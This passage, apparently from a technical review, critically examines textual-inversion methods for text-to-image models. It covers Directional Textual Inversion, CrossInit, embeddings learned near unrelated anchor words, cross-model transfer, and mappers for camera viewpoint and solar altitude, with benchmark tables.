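To test the turning effect, the paper measures the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each layer at the pseudo-word's position. The average was 21.33 degrees for standard textual inversion and 33.52 degrees for the paper's method. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the paper goes too far in describing the path of standard textual inversion's long vectors as nearly an identity mapping. Over the twelve layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, turns of 21.33 degrees would add up to 256 degrees. The proof bounds this sum, so for these vectors either its condition fails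 or its bound exceeds 180 degrees, the largest possible angle between two vectors. The bound is correct and explains why longer vectors tend to turn less, but it does not constrain real pseudo-words of this length.

Bui and colleagues studied whole prompts by taking 200 varied sentences containing "man", replacing that word with the pseudo-word at successive stages of training, and measuring distances between the encoder's outputs. As training went on, the outputs for the 200 prompts became more similar to each other and to those for simple prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the pseudo-word. The pictures looked more like the actor but matched the rest of the prompt less well. The shift helped with some prompts, such as "man writing in a red notebook", where early versions of the pseudo-word put too little emphasis on the man.

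Replacing a class word with a personalized word seems to shift the encoder output in a similar direction across prompts. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* by subtracting the output for a prompt with the class word from the output for the same prompt with the personalized word. Across prompts, the shifts had an average cosine of about 0.6 with each other and varied mainly along a few directions. Most of the experiments used methods such as DreamBooth that change the model's weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about a frozen encoder.

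### Keeping embeddings in familiar territory

Several groups had tried to keep learned embeddings near real words before anyone separated length from direction. *Encoder-based Domain Tuning for Fast Personalization of Text-to-Image Models* (2023) trains a network to predict an embedding from a photograph, and found that without a penalty the predictions strayed far from real words, overfitted, and edited poorly. Its successor, *Domain-Agnostic Tuning-Encoder for Fast Personalization of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), also trains such a network, but pulls each prediction towards the CLIP tokens nearest to it by cosine similarity while keeping different concepts apart. The rationale is that existing tokens are easy to edit but can't express a personal object, so the best embedding is close to them without coinciding with them. A cosine term like this constrains an embedding's direction but not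 its length.

*Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a set of general words such as "dog", "car" and "chair" as attractors during the search. It favours words related to the concept, so the embedding for a cat is pulled toward "pet" but not "airplane". The problem also occurs in image search. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) optimized pseudo-words for that task and found, as Cohen and colleagues had, that matching the image alone drove them into sparse regions of token embedding space, where they combined badly with other words. It added a term to keep them near the token embeddings.

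Pang and colleagues instead start the search from an output of the text encoder. They noticed that a learned embedding comes to resemble the encoder's output in both length and direction. They also found that feeding the output for a word such as "apple" back into the encoder as a token embedding gives almost the same picture as the word itself. This is possible because both kinds of vector have 1,024 entries in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their method, Cross Initialization (CrossInit), averages the token embeddings of 691 well-known people's names and runs the average through the encoder to get the starting point. A weak penalty on squared distance keeps the embedding near this point.

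On 200 face photographs with 20 prompts each, CrossInit scored higher than standard textual inversion on identity (0.252 versus 0.212, measured by a face-recognition network) and on agreement with the prompt (0.286 versus 0.250, measured by CLIP). It also took fewer steps, 320 versus 5,000. Pang and colleagues report that CrossInit works less well for things other than people.

CrossInit's results are hard to explain if length alone makes learned embeddings difficult to edit. Its vectors start and stay at the length that ordinary textual inversion drifts towards, far from every word in the vocabulary. By the derivation above, they should lose their position just as badly, yet they are easier to edit. A short search from a good starting direction apparently prevents some of the damage.

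Bui and colleagues instead correct the embedding after training, shortening it to a multiple of the class word's length and rotating it part of the way towards the class word. With textual inversion on everyday objects, this raised the generated images' agreement with the full prompt by 0.64 points on a 100-point scale but lowered their CLIP similarity to the reference images by 2.34.

### Directional Textual Inversion

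Kim, Park and colleagues fix the length from the beginning and let the optimizer choose only the direction. The embedding is m* · v, where m* is the average length of the vocabulary's embeddings. The possible directions v form the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in as many dimensions as the embedding has entries. Their method, Directional Textual Inversion (DTI), works as follows:

1. Take an anchor word for the object's class, such as "dog". Scale its embedding to length 1 and call the result μ. Start with v = μ.
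2. Compute the usual denoising loss with m* · v in the pseudo-word's place, and its gradient with respect to v.
3. Subtract κμ from the gradient, where κ is a small constant. This adds a steady pull towards the anchor word.
4. Remove the part of the gradient that points along v, so that what remains runs along the surface of the sphere.
5. Scale the remainder to length 1, so that a very large gradient cannot cause a very large step.
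6. Take a step of fixed size against it, divide the new vector by its length to put it back on the sphere, and return to step 2.

The pull has a statistical interpretation. Suppose that before seeing any photographs we expect directions near μ, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ μᵀv). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of the bell curve. Looking for the most probable direction given the photographs then means minimizing

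L(v) = L_denoising(m* v) − κ μᵀv

and the gradient of the last term is the constant −κμ. Kim, Park and colleagues set κ to 0.0001. Training took 500 steps and about seven minutes per subject on SDXL.

### Benchmark results

Kim, Park and colleagues tested each subject in the DreamBooth dataset with 40 prompts. They used DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, to measure how closely the images resembled the subject, and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, to measure how well they matched the prompt. They generated the images with SDXL and two sizes of SANA 1.5, whose text encoder is Google's language model Gemma. In the table, "rescaled" means that they trained vectors with standard textual inversion, then shortened them to the average length of the vocabulary's embeddings.

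| Method | SDXL: likeness / prompt | SANA 1.6B: likeness / prompt | SANA 4.8B: likeness / prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 / 0.292 | 0.480 / 0.621 | 0.446 / 0.646 |
| Rescaled | 0.243 / 0.466 | 0.253 / 0.655 | 0.287 / 0.548 |
| CrossInit | 0.545 / 0.464 | 0.344 / 0.614 | 0.299 / 0.622 |
| DTI | 0.450 / 0.522 | 0.479 / 0.744 | 0.452 / 0.757 |

On SDXL, DTI follows prompts much better than textual inversion but loses a fifth of the likeness, so part of its gain comes from trading likeness for editability. CrossInit keeps nearly all the likeness on SDXL and achieves most of DTI's improvement in prompt following. On both versions of SANA, DTI matches the likeness of textual inversion and raises the prompt score by more than 0.1. The SANA results are much better evidence that controlling the vector removes a real defect.

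The length of a learned embedding can't simply be separated from its direction after the search, because the optimizer chose that direction for a vector so long that the layers could barely turn it. Once the embedding is rescaled to a normal length, the layers turn it freely, and the subject's appearance is presumably lost in the process. On the larger SANA model, rescaling even reduced agreement with the prompt.

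A set of variants on SDXL separates the method's ingredients more cleanly:

| Fixed length | Pull κ | Likeness | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary minimum | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| Vocabulary average | 0.0001 | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| 5.0 | 0.0001 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Vocabulary average | 0 | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Vocabulary average | 0.0005 | 0.278 | 0.688 |

With everything else equal, a length of 5.0 lowers both scores, which is the most direct evidence that excessive length does harm. The shortest length is far worse, though the bound doesn't cover that case. The reason may be that when m is tiny, p/m in the normalization formula is much larger than v, so the layers receive mostly position information and very little about the word.

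The variant without a pull has a prompt score half again as high as textual inversion's, but its likeness score is about a tenth lower. Adding the pull improves one score at the expense of the other. Adding it also means choosing which solution to look for, since working embeddings also exist close to unrelated words.

Methods other than DTI also perform well. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) introduces NeTI, which trains a small network to supply a different embedding for each denoising step and each layer of the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NeTI scored 0.408 for likeness and 0.579 for prompt agreement, while DTI scored 0.418 and 0.554. Kim, Park and colleagues describe DTI as having the best balance, but these scores could also be read as a tie.

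In a survey of 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with four sets of answers discarded as invalid, DTI ranked above textual inversion and CrossInit for both likeness to the subject and agreement with the prompt. On SDXL, however, textual inversion had the higher DINOv2 score for likeness. A pseudo-word of normal length still does not behave like a noun in every respect. DTI fails on subjects with fine detail, such as a patterned backpack, and on prompts that change an attribute, such as "a purple" followed by the subject.

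DTI's clearest advantage is on SANA, where part of the theory does not apply. SANA's text encoder, Gemma, encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention computation instead of adding position vectors to its token embeddings. The term p in the derivation is therefore missing, and long vectors cannot lose their position in the way described for CLIP. The limited turning could still apply, because Gemma also normalizes its inputs, and staying near the anchor word's direction could still help. Kim, Park and colleagues leave encoders with other normalization and position schemes to future work.

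### Moving between two learned concepts

Because all DTI vectors have the same length, one can travel from one to another along the surface of the sphere. If u and w are two learned directions with an angle θ between them, the point a fraction α of the way along is

[sin((1 − α)θ) · u + sin(αθ) · w] / sin θ

This is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp. Kim, Park and colleagues put the interpolated vectors into prompts and generated a picture for each. The pictures between a dog and a teapot showed teapots with more and more of the dog's features, those between a dog and a cat showed an animal with traits of both, and those between a young boy and an older woman showed a face that changed in age and appearance together. Straight-line interpolation between vectors from standard textual inversion often gave incoherent pictures halfway.

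They also scaled textual inversion's vectors to length 1, interpolated between them with slerp, and multiplied the result by the length of either the dog's or the teapot's vector, but none of these versions gave a smooth transition. The difference must therefore come from the endpoints and the length of the vectors along the path, not from the formula for the path.

No token lies on the path from dog to teapot, yet the model draws sensible hybrids all along it. This shows only that some paths through non-lexical regions are smooth, since others in the same frozen model are not. DTI favours smooth paths by construction because it holds every endpoint at the length of a normal word and pulls it towards "dog" or "teapot". Some gradual change is also inevitable because both the encoder and the denoiser are continuous functions. The denoiser also learned to turn noise into plausible pictures,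 which makes a tidy hybrid easier to get than it looks.

Kim, Park and colleagues display steps at 0, every 0.05 from 0.35 to 0.65, and 1. They chose these steps for better visualization, which suggests that most of the visible change happens in the middle third and that equal steps in the space do not produce equal changes in appearance. They show examples but no counts, so the share of concept pairs that blend well is unknown.

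A useful comparison would be slerp between the plain vocabulary vectors for "dog" and "teapot", scaled to the same length. If this also produced good hybrids, the smoothness would be a property of the region around the vocabulary, and textual inversion would merely have produced vectors outside it. If it didn't, the dog-teapots would be mostly due to the optimizer. The published comparisons use only learned vectors, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

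## Working embeddings close to unrelated words

Directional Textual Inversion pulls each learned embedding towards the word for its own class, so the vector for a particular dog stays near "dog". Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, instead held embeddings near words that mostly had nothing to do with the pictures. They found working vectors beside every word they tried, so the nearest word does not determine what a model does with a vector. A vector beside "cat" could make it draw a vase, for example. A revised version, *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025), adds several controls and compares these vectors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an optimizer has changed slightly to alter a model's response.

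### The experiment with anchor words

The experiment used three models with CLIP-type text encoders. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates pictures. OWL-v2 is an object detector that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph that match a short description. The third model, a version of CLIP, classifies a photograph by choosing the text with the highest cosine similarity to it from several options.

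Trabucco and colleagues drew ten concepts at random from each of four image collections and used eight photographs of each concept. ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC supplied ordinary categories such as sombrero, umbrella and train. The DreamBooth dataset supplied individual objects, including a vase, a toy duck and a plush sloth.

The concept names also supplied the anchor words, the existing words that the learned embeddings had to stay near. An anchor had to be a single token in all three models, so "hat" replaced "sombrero". Trabucco and colleagues paired every concept with all ten anchors from its collection, so one pairing in ten matched a concept with its own anchor. With 40 concepts, ten anchors per concept, three models and four limits on the distance from the anchor, there were 4,800 searches.

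Each search ran for 1,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 8. Stable Diffusion used the usual denoising loss. For the detector and the classifier, the loss rewarded high cosine similarity between the text and images (or parts of images) that showed the concept, and low similarity between the text and those that didn't.

The 2024 paper describes each result as a single word embedding, but its settings list four vectors per concept. If all four had to stay near the anchor, Stable Diffusion's encoder received something like four slightly altered copies of "cat" in a row. The search could then adjust 4 × 1,024 numbers instead of 1,024.

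### Why the anchor remains the nearest word

Let a be the anchor's embedding and D the distance from a to the nearest other token embedding. The constraint on a learned embedding v is

‖v − a‖ / D ≤ δ

so v must lie in a ball of radius δD around the anchor. Trabucco and colleagues set δ to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. They enforced the limit by projected gradient descent: whenever a step took v out of the ball, they moved it back to the nearest point on the surface.

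At δ = 0.5, no other token can be closer to v than the anchor is. Take any other token embedding w. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from w to a is no longer than the route through v:

‖w − a‖ ≤ ‖w − v‖ + ‖v − a‖

Rearranging this, and using the facts that ‖w − a‖ is at least D and ‖v − a‖ is at most δD, gives

‖w − v‖ ≥ ‖w − a‖ − ‖v − a‖ ≥ (1 − δ)D

For δ = 0.5, every other token is therefore at least D/2 from v, while the anchor is at most D/2 away. A tie is possible only if v lies exactly halfway between the anchor and another token at distance D. At δ = 1, the anchor is no longer guaranteed to be the nearest token, because v could coincide with that other token.

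The same limit separates the solutions for different anchors. Two anchors are at least as far apart as either anchor's D, so their balls of radius D/2 can touch at one point but cannot overlap. An embedding found beside "cat" and one found beside "candle" must therefore be different vectors unless both lie at that point, even if they produce images of the same thing.

### What the searches found

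In all three models, performance levelled off at δ = 0.5. Embeddings restricted to this distance from their anchor worked about as well as those from a further 1,200 searches with no distance limit. In the Stable Diffusion samples, an embedding near "cat" produces a red vase. Embeddings for the toy duck near "vase" and "candle" produce nearly identical images, so the model's processing of these separate inputs must converge somewhere between input and image. OWL-v2 likewise detected donuts, cups and umbrellas using embeddings near the names of other objects.

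At δ = 0.5, the 2025 version compares each concept's score when the anchor is its own name with its average score for the other nine words, and finds no clear difference. With ten concepts per collection, this comparison could miss a small effect. Some of the other nine words are also fairly close in meaning to the concept, such as "horse" for a cow or "boot" for a sneaker. But the embedding for a vase also worked close to "cat", which is an unrelated word.

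This result shows that the word nearest to an embedding is a poor guide to what the embedding does. Trabucco and colleagues cite a similar finding in language models. Khashabi and colleagues (2022) showed that the text nearest to a soft prompt often has nothing to do with the prompt's task.

### How large the neighbourhood is

Euclidean neighbours are often unrelated in meaning, so D may be the distance to some short, meaningless token. That distance has little to do with how far a vector can move before it stops resembling the anchor.

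With the invented lengths from the previous section, this objection matters little at δ = 0.5. If the anchor has length 0.4 and the nearest token is 0.41 away, the embedding can move by up to 0.205, which turns it by at most arcsin(0.205/0.4), or about 31 degrees. A related word with a cosine of 0.4 to the anchor is 66 degrees from it, and so at least 35 degrees from the learned embedding. The anchor therefore remains the nearest of these words by angle as well as by distance. At δ = 1, however, the embedding can move farther than the anchor's length, so it could point in any direction. Trabucco and colleagues do not report D for their anchors, so the real angles could be larger or smaller.

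Random shifts are a better test of whether points near an anchor word's embedding generally keep the word's meaning. In the 2025 version, Trabucco and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry of the anchor embeddings. In 1,024 dimensions, the resulting shift is about 0.01 · √1,024 = 0.32 long, compared with 0.205 in the example. The shifted embeddings still worked almost as well as the original words, even though an optimized shift of similar or smaller size can turn the embedding of "cat" into one for a vase.

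The number of dimensions helps to explain the difference. Let s be any score of how strongly the model's output resembles a vase, and g the gradient of s at the anchor. For a small shift ε,

s(a + ε) ≈ s(a) + g · ε

The last term is largest when ε points along g, where it equals ‖g‖ ‖ε‖. In a random direction its typical size is only ‖g‖ ‖ε‖ / √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 1,024, the best direction is 32 times as effective as a typical random one, or 64 times with four vectors. These ratios are rough because the encoder is not linear over such distances, but they show why random sampling would almost never find what the optimizer finds.

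The random shifts suggest that each neighbourhood contains some vectors that produce a vase, but that they make up a very small share of it. Nearly all of the space around "cat" still produces cats. This is a narrower claim than the 2024 paper's description of working solutions as being everywhere.

### Fracturing

Trabucco and colleagues call this pattern fracturing. In the 2024 version, the term means that the set of vectors for a concept is disconnected, with pieces near every anchor word. In the 2025 version, it means that many redundant solutions are scattered over token embedding space.

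The experiment supports the later definition better than the earlier one. It found vase vectors in two separate balls, but the set may still be connected, because a continuous path of vase vectors might run between the balls through the space outside both. Random sampling would probably miss a narrow path. To settle the question, someone would have to search for paths along which the model keeps drawing the vase. Kim and colleagues test a path in this way when they interpolate between a dog and a teapot, but those endpoints are different concepts.

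Trabucco and colleagues also conclude that learned embeddings are not simple sums of existing ones, so the vector for an orange cat is not "orange" plus "cat". However, if the vocabulary's vectors span the whole space, as one would expect with tens of thousands of vectors in 1,024 dimensions, every vector is some weighted sum of them. A solution beside "strawberry" could be written as "strawberry" plus small amounts of many other tokens. The searches show that the sum need not contain any word a person would choose, but they do not rule out that "orange" plus "cat" would also work.

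### From strawberry to sombrero

To see where in the encoder the change happens, Trabucco and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion's 24-layer text encoder cut off after a chosen number of layers. In one example, they used an embedding for a sombrero learned close to the anchor "strawberry". The model drew strawberries when it used only the early layers, and drew sombreros only when the last layers were included.

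They also looked at the vector at the end of the prompt, which collects information from the words before it, after layers 1, 8, 16 and 24. They used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours stay together. Prompts with the same anchor formed groups after layers 1, 8 and 16, but after layer 24 the prompts were grouped by the concept the search had targeted. The detector and the classifier, whose encoders have 12 layers, showed a similar pattern.

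Trabucco and colleagues describe the solutions as targeting the final layers, which may go further than the test supports. Because the encoder is a continuous function, a vector close enough to "strawberry" must produce nearly the same output as "strawberry" after the first layer. A small initial difference needs several layers to grow, so the target is likely to appear late even if no layer is special. The 2025 version describes a gradual shift from the anchor towards the target, which is possible because these embeddings are short enough for the layers to change their direction.

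The layer test lacks a comparison with ordinary phrases whose meaning depends on context. The encoder must also use context to interpret "hot dog" as food, and the model might well draw an animal if the encoder were cut off early. If so, a late change of meaning would be normal for some real phrases and not a sign of an adversarial input. The single words used as anchors do not provide this comparison because their meaning is the same in early and late layers.

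### Carrying embeddings from one model to another

If a learned embedding encoded a concept in the same way as a word does, it might also work in another model. The models have different embedding tables, so Trabucco and colleagues first needed a way to translate between them. They used the more than 40,000 tokens that two models have in common. Let Y be a matrix whose rows are these tokens' embeddings in the first model, and X a matrix with the same tokens in the second. The map is the matrix T that makes YT as close as possible to X in total squared error:

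T = (YᵀY)⁻¹ YᵀX

Ordinary linear regression predicts each entry of a token's vector in the second model as a weighted sum of the entries of its vector in the first. The same weights then map learned embeddings from the first model to the second.

Since the map is linear, it treats the anchor and the learned shift separately. If v = a + ε is a learned embedding, written as a row, then

vT = aT + εT

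The first term should be close to the anchor word in the second model. The second term is useful only if the second model responds to the translated shift the way the first model responded to the original.

The table gives the best result among the four image collections for each direction of transfer. The percentages compare the transferred embeddings with embeddings trained directly for the new task, and they come from the 1,200 searches without a distance limit.

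| Trained for | Used for | Best relative performance | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Generation | 84% | PASCAL VOC |
| Generation | Classification | 59% | COCO |
| Detection | Generation | 30% | PASCAL VOC |
| Generation | Detection | 28% | ImageNet |
| Classification | Detection | 28% | ImageNet |
| Detection | Classification | 26% | COCO |

The low figures are less impressive than they look, because one search in ten started from the concept's own name or a close substitute. In picture generation, a map that kept only the starting word would therefore still produce the right category about a tenth of the time.

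According to Trabucco and colleagues, a transferred embedding snaps to the nearest word that both models know and loses its fine adjustment. The sample pictures fit this account for individual objects. With embeddings trained for classification, Stable Diffusion generated the right common category but not the details of a particular DreamBooth object. With embeddings trained for detection, it generally generated neither.

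Nine in ten of the searches behind the 84% figure began at a word other than the target, yet the embedding usually kept the target category after transfer, so transfer does not always return an embedding to its starting word. Without a distance limit, the search may have moved the embedding close to the word for the category, or to some other direction that both models associate with it. Solutions confined to a ball with δ below 1 mostly transferred poorly.

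### Whether the map is to blame

Learned embeddings may fail to transfer between models because a linear map is too crude to translate them, not because of the embeddings themselves. The 2025 version tests this in three ways. First, it leaves the anchor words out of the regression and then translates their ordinary embeddings, which perform nearly as well as the second model's own embeddings, with a small loss for detection. Second, it adds random noise to the anchor embeddings before translating them, which works almost as well. Third, it replaces the linear map with a small neural network of two layers and 4,096 hidden units, and the learned embeddings transfer slightly worse.

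Trabucco and colleagues also measured how similarly the models arrange their shared tokens, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, with each column of X and Y shifted to have an average of zero, this is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements match up to rotation and overall scale. The linear score was 0.633 for generation and classification, 0.514 for generation and detection, and 0.506 for detection and classification. The pair with the highest score also transferred best, which suggests that some of the failure with the detector comes from real differences between the embedding tables.

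From these controls, Trabucco and colleagues conclude that learned embeddings fail to transfer mainly because they are adversarial. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Random noise has little effect on the first model's behavior, so a map that garbled the noise completely could still pass the second test. The neural network was trained on the same tokens as the linear map, with no learned embeddings. The three tests therefore show how well the maps handle words and the points near them, but not whether a map can carry over the particular shifts that an optimizer finds.

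A more informative test would fit the map to pairs of learned embeddings for the same concepts, one from each model, and then try it on other concepts. If that map also failed, the shifts would probably be specific to each model. If it succeeded, the models would share structure in the space between words that cannot be found from the vocabulary alone. In practice, the published result means that knowing how two models' words correspond does not let a user reliably move a learned embedding between them.

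### What the scores could detect

A second CLIP model, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, matched each picture from Stable Diffusion to one of the ten concept names in the relevant collection. The score was the share of pictures matched to the target. The result is unlikely to come from the optimizer exploiting flaws in this classifier, because the search used the denoising loss and had no access to the classifier, and the sample pictures visibly show the right objects. On real photographs, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time for ImageNet, 97.5% for DreamBooth, 88.8% for COCO and 95.0% for PASCAL VOC.

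A more serious limitation is that the score is coarse. When the other choices are objects such as a clock or a backpack, any recognizable vase counts as a success, even if it looks nothing like the one in the photographs. The levelling off at δ = 0.5 may therefore mean only that the category was already right. Gal and colleagues found in 2022 that embeddings kept near their starting word captured less detail. Both findings can be true, since a short move may be enough to produce a vase but not the exact pattern on it.

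The score also doesn't measure editability, such as whether a vase vector beside "cat" still works when the prompt adds a beach or asks for an oil painting. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of word matters for such prompts. They replaced the standard class words with one or two words that Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, suggested from the photographs. For standard textual inversion on SDXL, this changed likeness only from 0.561 to 0.583 and agreement with the prompt from 0.292 to 0.273. For their own method, which pulls the vector towards the word throughout the search, likeness rose from 0.450 to 0.520 and prompt agreement fell from 0.522 to 0.391. Both sets of words described the subject, so the effect of an unrelated anchor on editing is still unknown.

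### Short moves and very long vectors

These solutions differ from the vectors of length 20 or more that Kim and colleagues obtained from standard textual inversion, mostly because the two studies used different optimizer settings. The table uses the earlier estimate of AdamW's first step for both studies, since plain Adam scales its steps in the same way.

| | Kim and colleagues, standard textual inversion | Trabucco and colleagues |
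|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.02 (0.005 times a batch size of 4) | 0.0001 |
| Entries per vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| Approximate length of first step | 0.55 | 0.0032 |
| Number of steps | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approximate distance if all steps were this long and in one direction | 277 | 3.2 |

The figures for Kim and colleagues apply to the smaller of SDXL's two text encoders. A vector that starts at a length of about 0.4 could hardly grow beyond 4 with the settings Trabucco and colleagues list, even without a distance limit.

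Step size also explains why standard runs miss the nearby solutions. In the earlier example, the ball at δ = 0.5 had a radius of about 0.2. A first step of 0.55 leaves the ball, whereas an optimizer taking steps of 0.0032 needs at least 64 of them to reach the edge and can explore the inside on the way. A learned embedding therefore doesn't need to be very long to produce the right category of object, and its distance from the vocabulary depends heavily on how the optimizer moved.

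## Embeddings for viewpoint, sunlight and other graded properties

Camera angle varies continuously, but ordinary words name only a few angles, such as "side view" or "from above". Writing the number in the prompt helps little, even with recent generators. In *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens*, Lu, Fowlkes and Berg (2026) gave GPT-5 three prompts for a white sedan at different angles to the left or right of the front view, and the car faced nearly the same way each time. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for clocks showing a given time. Fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands within 6° of the right position, and many showed ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements.

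Several groups train a small network, called a mapper, that takes a number such as an angle and outputs an embedding, so they don't have to search for a new pseudo-word for every angle. A user can then enter any value, including values that no training image had. The images generated for those unseen values are evidence about whether the generator already represented the property in an orderly way.

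### A separate embedding for each layer and noise level

Some of these mappers produce more than one embedding per concept. The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, which work at four resolutions from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64. Normally all 16 receive the same encoder output. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) encodes the prompt 16 times, with a different embedding in the pseudo-word's position each time, and sends each result to a different layer. This increases the input for a concept from 768 numbers to 12,288.

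Nobody could type such an input, even if all 16 embeddings were rows of the vocabulary table, because a typed prompt is a single sequence of tokens and every layer receives the same encoding of it. These inputs are therefore non-lexical in a stronger sense than a single pseudo-word, which an existing token could in principle replace.

The 16 prompts can still be ordinary words, which makes it possible to test what each layer does. When Voynov and colleagues sent "green lizard" to the low-resolution layers and "red cube" to the high-resolution ones, the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts gave a green cube. They then took 64 random pairs of prompts of the form "red house, graffiti" and switched the layers from one prompt to the other in stages, starting at the lowest resolution. Measured by CLIP similarity, the object changed once the low-resolution layers had the new prompt. The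 colour changed fully only when all the layers had it, and the style changed in between.

Extended Textual Inversion (XTI) optimizes all 16 embeddings with the usual denoising loss. On 15 subjects, 500 steps of XTI gave better likeness and better agreement with the prompt than 5,000 steps of ordinary textual inversion. In earlier experiments, placing several learned vectors side by side in one prompt made editing worse. XTI probably avoids this because each layer receives only one pseudo-word, so the extra vectors do not compete with the other words for attention.

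Voynov and colleagues also found that XTI's embeddings lie in denser parts of the vocabulary's distribution than those from ordinary textual inversion. XTI's shorter search may explain some of this, since ordinary textual inversion also followed prompts better when they stopped it at 500 steps.

NeTI, the method from *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization*, varies the embedding with the noise level too. With 50 generation steps and 16 layers, a concept has 800 vectors, or 614,400 numbers, all produced by a mapper with about 460,000 parameters. To see what each noise level contributes, the paper uses the embeddings for one level throughout generation. Those for the highest noise level give a teapot's general structure and colour scheme but not its exact pattern. Embeddings for lower levels add such details, though no single level captures all of them.

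NeTI can also make likeness adjustable. During training, it switches off a random number of units at the end of the mapper's last hidden layer, so the earlier units come to hold the most important information. Switching off more units at generation time gives a coarser version of the concept that is easier to edit. This gradation comes from the training procedure, which imposed an order on the hidden units.

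The division of labour between layers may not carry over to newer generators. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how Qwen-Image processes text and image tokens together in each block, using joint attention. The text vectors change from block to block, so no fixed encoder output is available to replace at each layer. A per-layer input would have to overwrite vectors that already contain information from the image.

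### Camera position

Stable Diffusion can fill in the surroundings of a photographed car with shadows and reflections that match it. This led Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023), in *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, to ask whether a model trained only on flat images had learned something about three-dimensional scenes. Their method, ViewNeTI, computes an embedding for a camera position as

v = M(γ(R, t, ℓ))

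where R is a matrix of camera parameters, t is the noise level and ℓ is the denoiser layer. The function γ expands these numbers into sines and cosines of various frequencies, and M is a mapper with 140,000 parameters. The program scales v to the length of the embedding for "object" and puts it at the start of a prompt, before "a photo of a statue". Training lowers the usual denoising loss on photographs from known camera positions. It changes only M, leaving the text encoder and the denoiser as they were.

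For a single scene, Burgess and colleagues used three to nine photographs from DTU, a collection that shows real objects from many known positions. A mapper trained on six photographs produced good views from new positions between the training cameras. At positions outside their range, the object still looked right but its pose was wrong. These judgements are by eye, with no measurement of the pose error in degrees. The mapper also failed on other scenes, because its embeddings had encoded the content of the training scene as well as the viewpoint.

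Burgess and colleagues therefore trained one view mapper across 88 scenes and gave each scene a separate mapper for its appearance. The shared view embedding then had some effect on new subjects. When placed before "A brown teddy bear", it turned the bear, though the backgrounds still resembled the training photographs.

They also used it to predict other views of an unfamiliar object from a single photograph, after training a new scene mapper for about an hour. On LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between two images (lower is better), ViewNeTI scored 0.378 and the next best method scored 0.421. On PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel (higher is better), ViewNeTI scored 10.9, well below the best method's 16.5. A realistic picture would produce these scores if the object were slightly out of place, and Burgess and colleagues report errors in the exact pose as well as invented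 details.

They regard the failure outside the training range as solved by training on 88 scenes. However, those scenes share a set of camera positions that covers the whole range, so the test only presented a new object at positions the view mapper had already learned from other objects.

Burgess and colleagues conclude that the mapper most likely found a control that already existed in token embedding space, because six photographs provide little data for learning a new one. They also infer that Stable Diffusion probably contains a representation of three-dimensional scenes. This second conclusion needs more evidence than the first, because a model that had learned how statues look from many neighbouring angles could draw the in-between views without representing the statue's three-dimensional shape.

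### The height of the sun

Doğan, Hoh and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Altitude Guided Scene Illumination*, apply the same idea to daylight in driving scenes. Their input is the sun's altitude, meaning its angle above the horizon, which is negative after sunset. They calculate it from the place and time of each photograph in nuScenes, a driving dataset, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

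Light changes quickly around sunset and very little near midday, so an even scale would squeeze the interesting part into a narrow range. Doğan and colleagues divide the altitudes at −6°, −4° and −2° and give each of the four intervals a quarter of a scale from 0 to 1:

â = (i + r) / 4

Here i is the number of complete intervals below the sun's altitude, and r is the fraction of the way the altitude lies through its own interval. At −5°, i is 1 and r is 0.5, so â is 0.375. A two-degree interval at dusk takes up as much of the scale as the whole range from −2° to the highest solar altitude in the data. A small network converts â into the embeddings of a lighting pseudo-word for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

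A second pseudo-word, trained separately on daytime images, captures the general look of the driving photographs. Generation uses the lighting pseudo-word for the first 15 steps and the second pseudo-word for the last 15. This order is consistent with the NeTI result that the earliest, noisiest steps determine the overall colour scheme.

Doğan and colleagues evaluated the pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. They also estimated the grain, or image noise, because cameras produce more of it in poor light. The table gives their results at four settings, with altitudes calculated from the formula above. The last two columns show the change in noise from the previous row.

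| Scaled altitude | Sun's altitude | FID | Noise change, generated | Noise change, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest in the data | 145.3 | – | – |
| 0.33 | About −5.4° | 122.9 | −0.137 | −0.191 |
| 0.66 | About −2.7° | 135.8 | +0.505 | +0.365 |
| 1 | Highest in the data | 144.8 | −1.223 | −1.389 |

The noise always changes in the right direction, but the size of the change is off by 12% to 38%. This is indirect evidence about illumination. Nobody estimated the sun's altitude from the generated pictures, so the accuracy of the control in degrees is unknown. The FID values are also rough, since they were computed from only 64 generated images per prompt.

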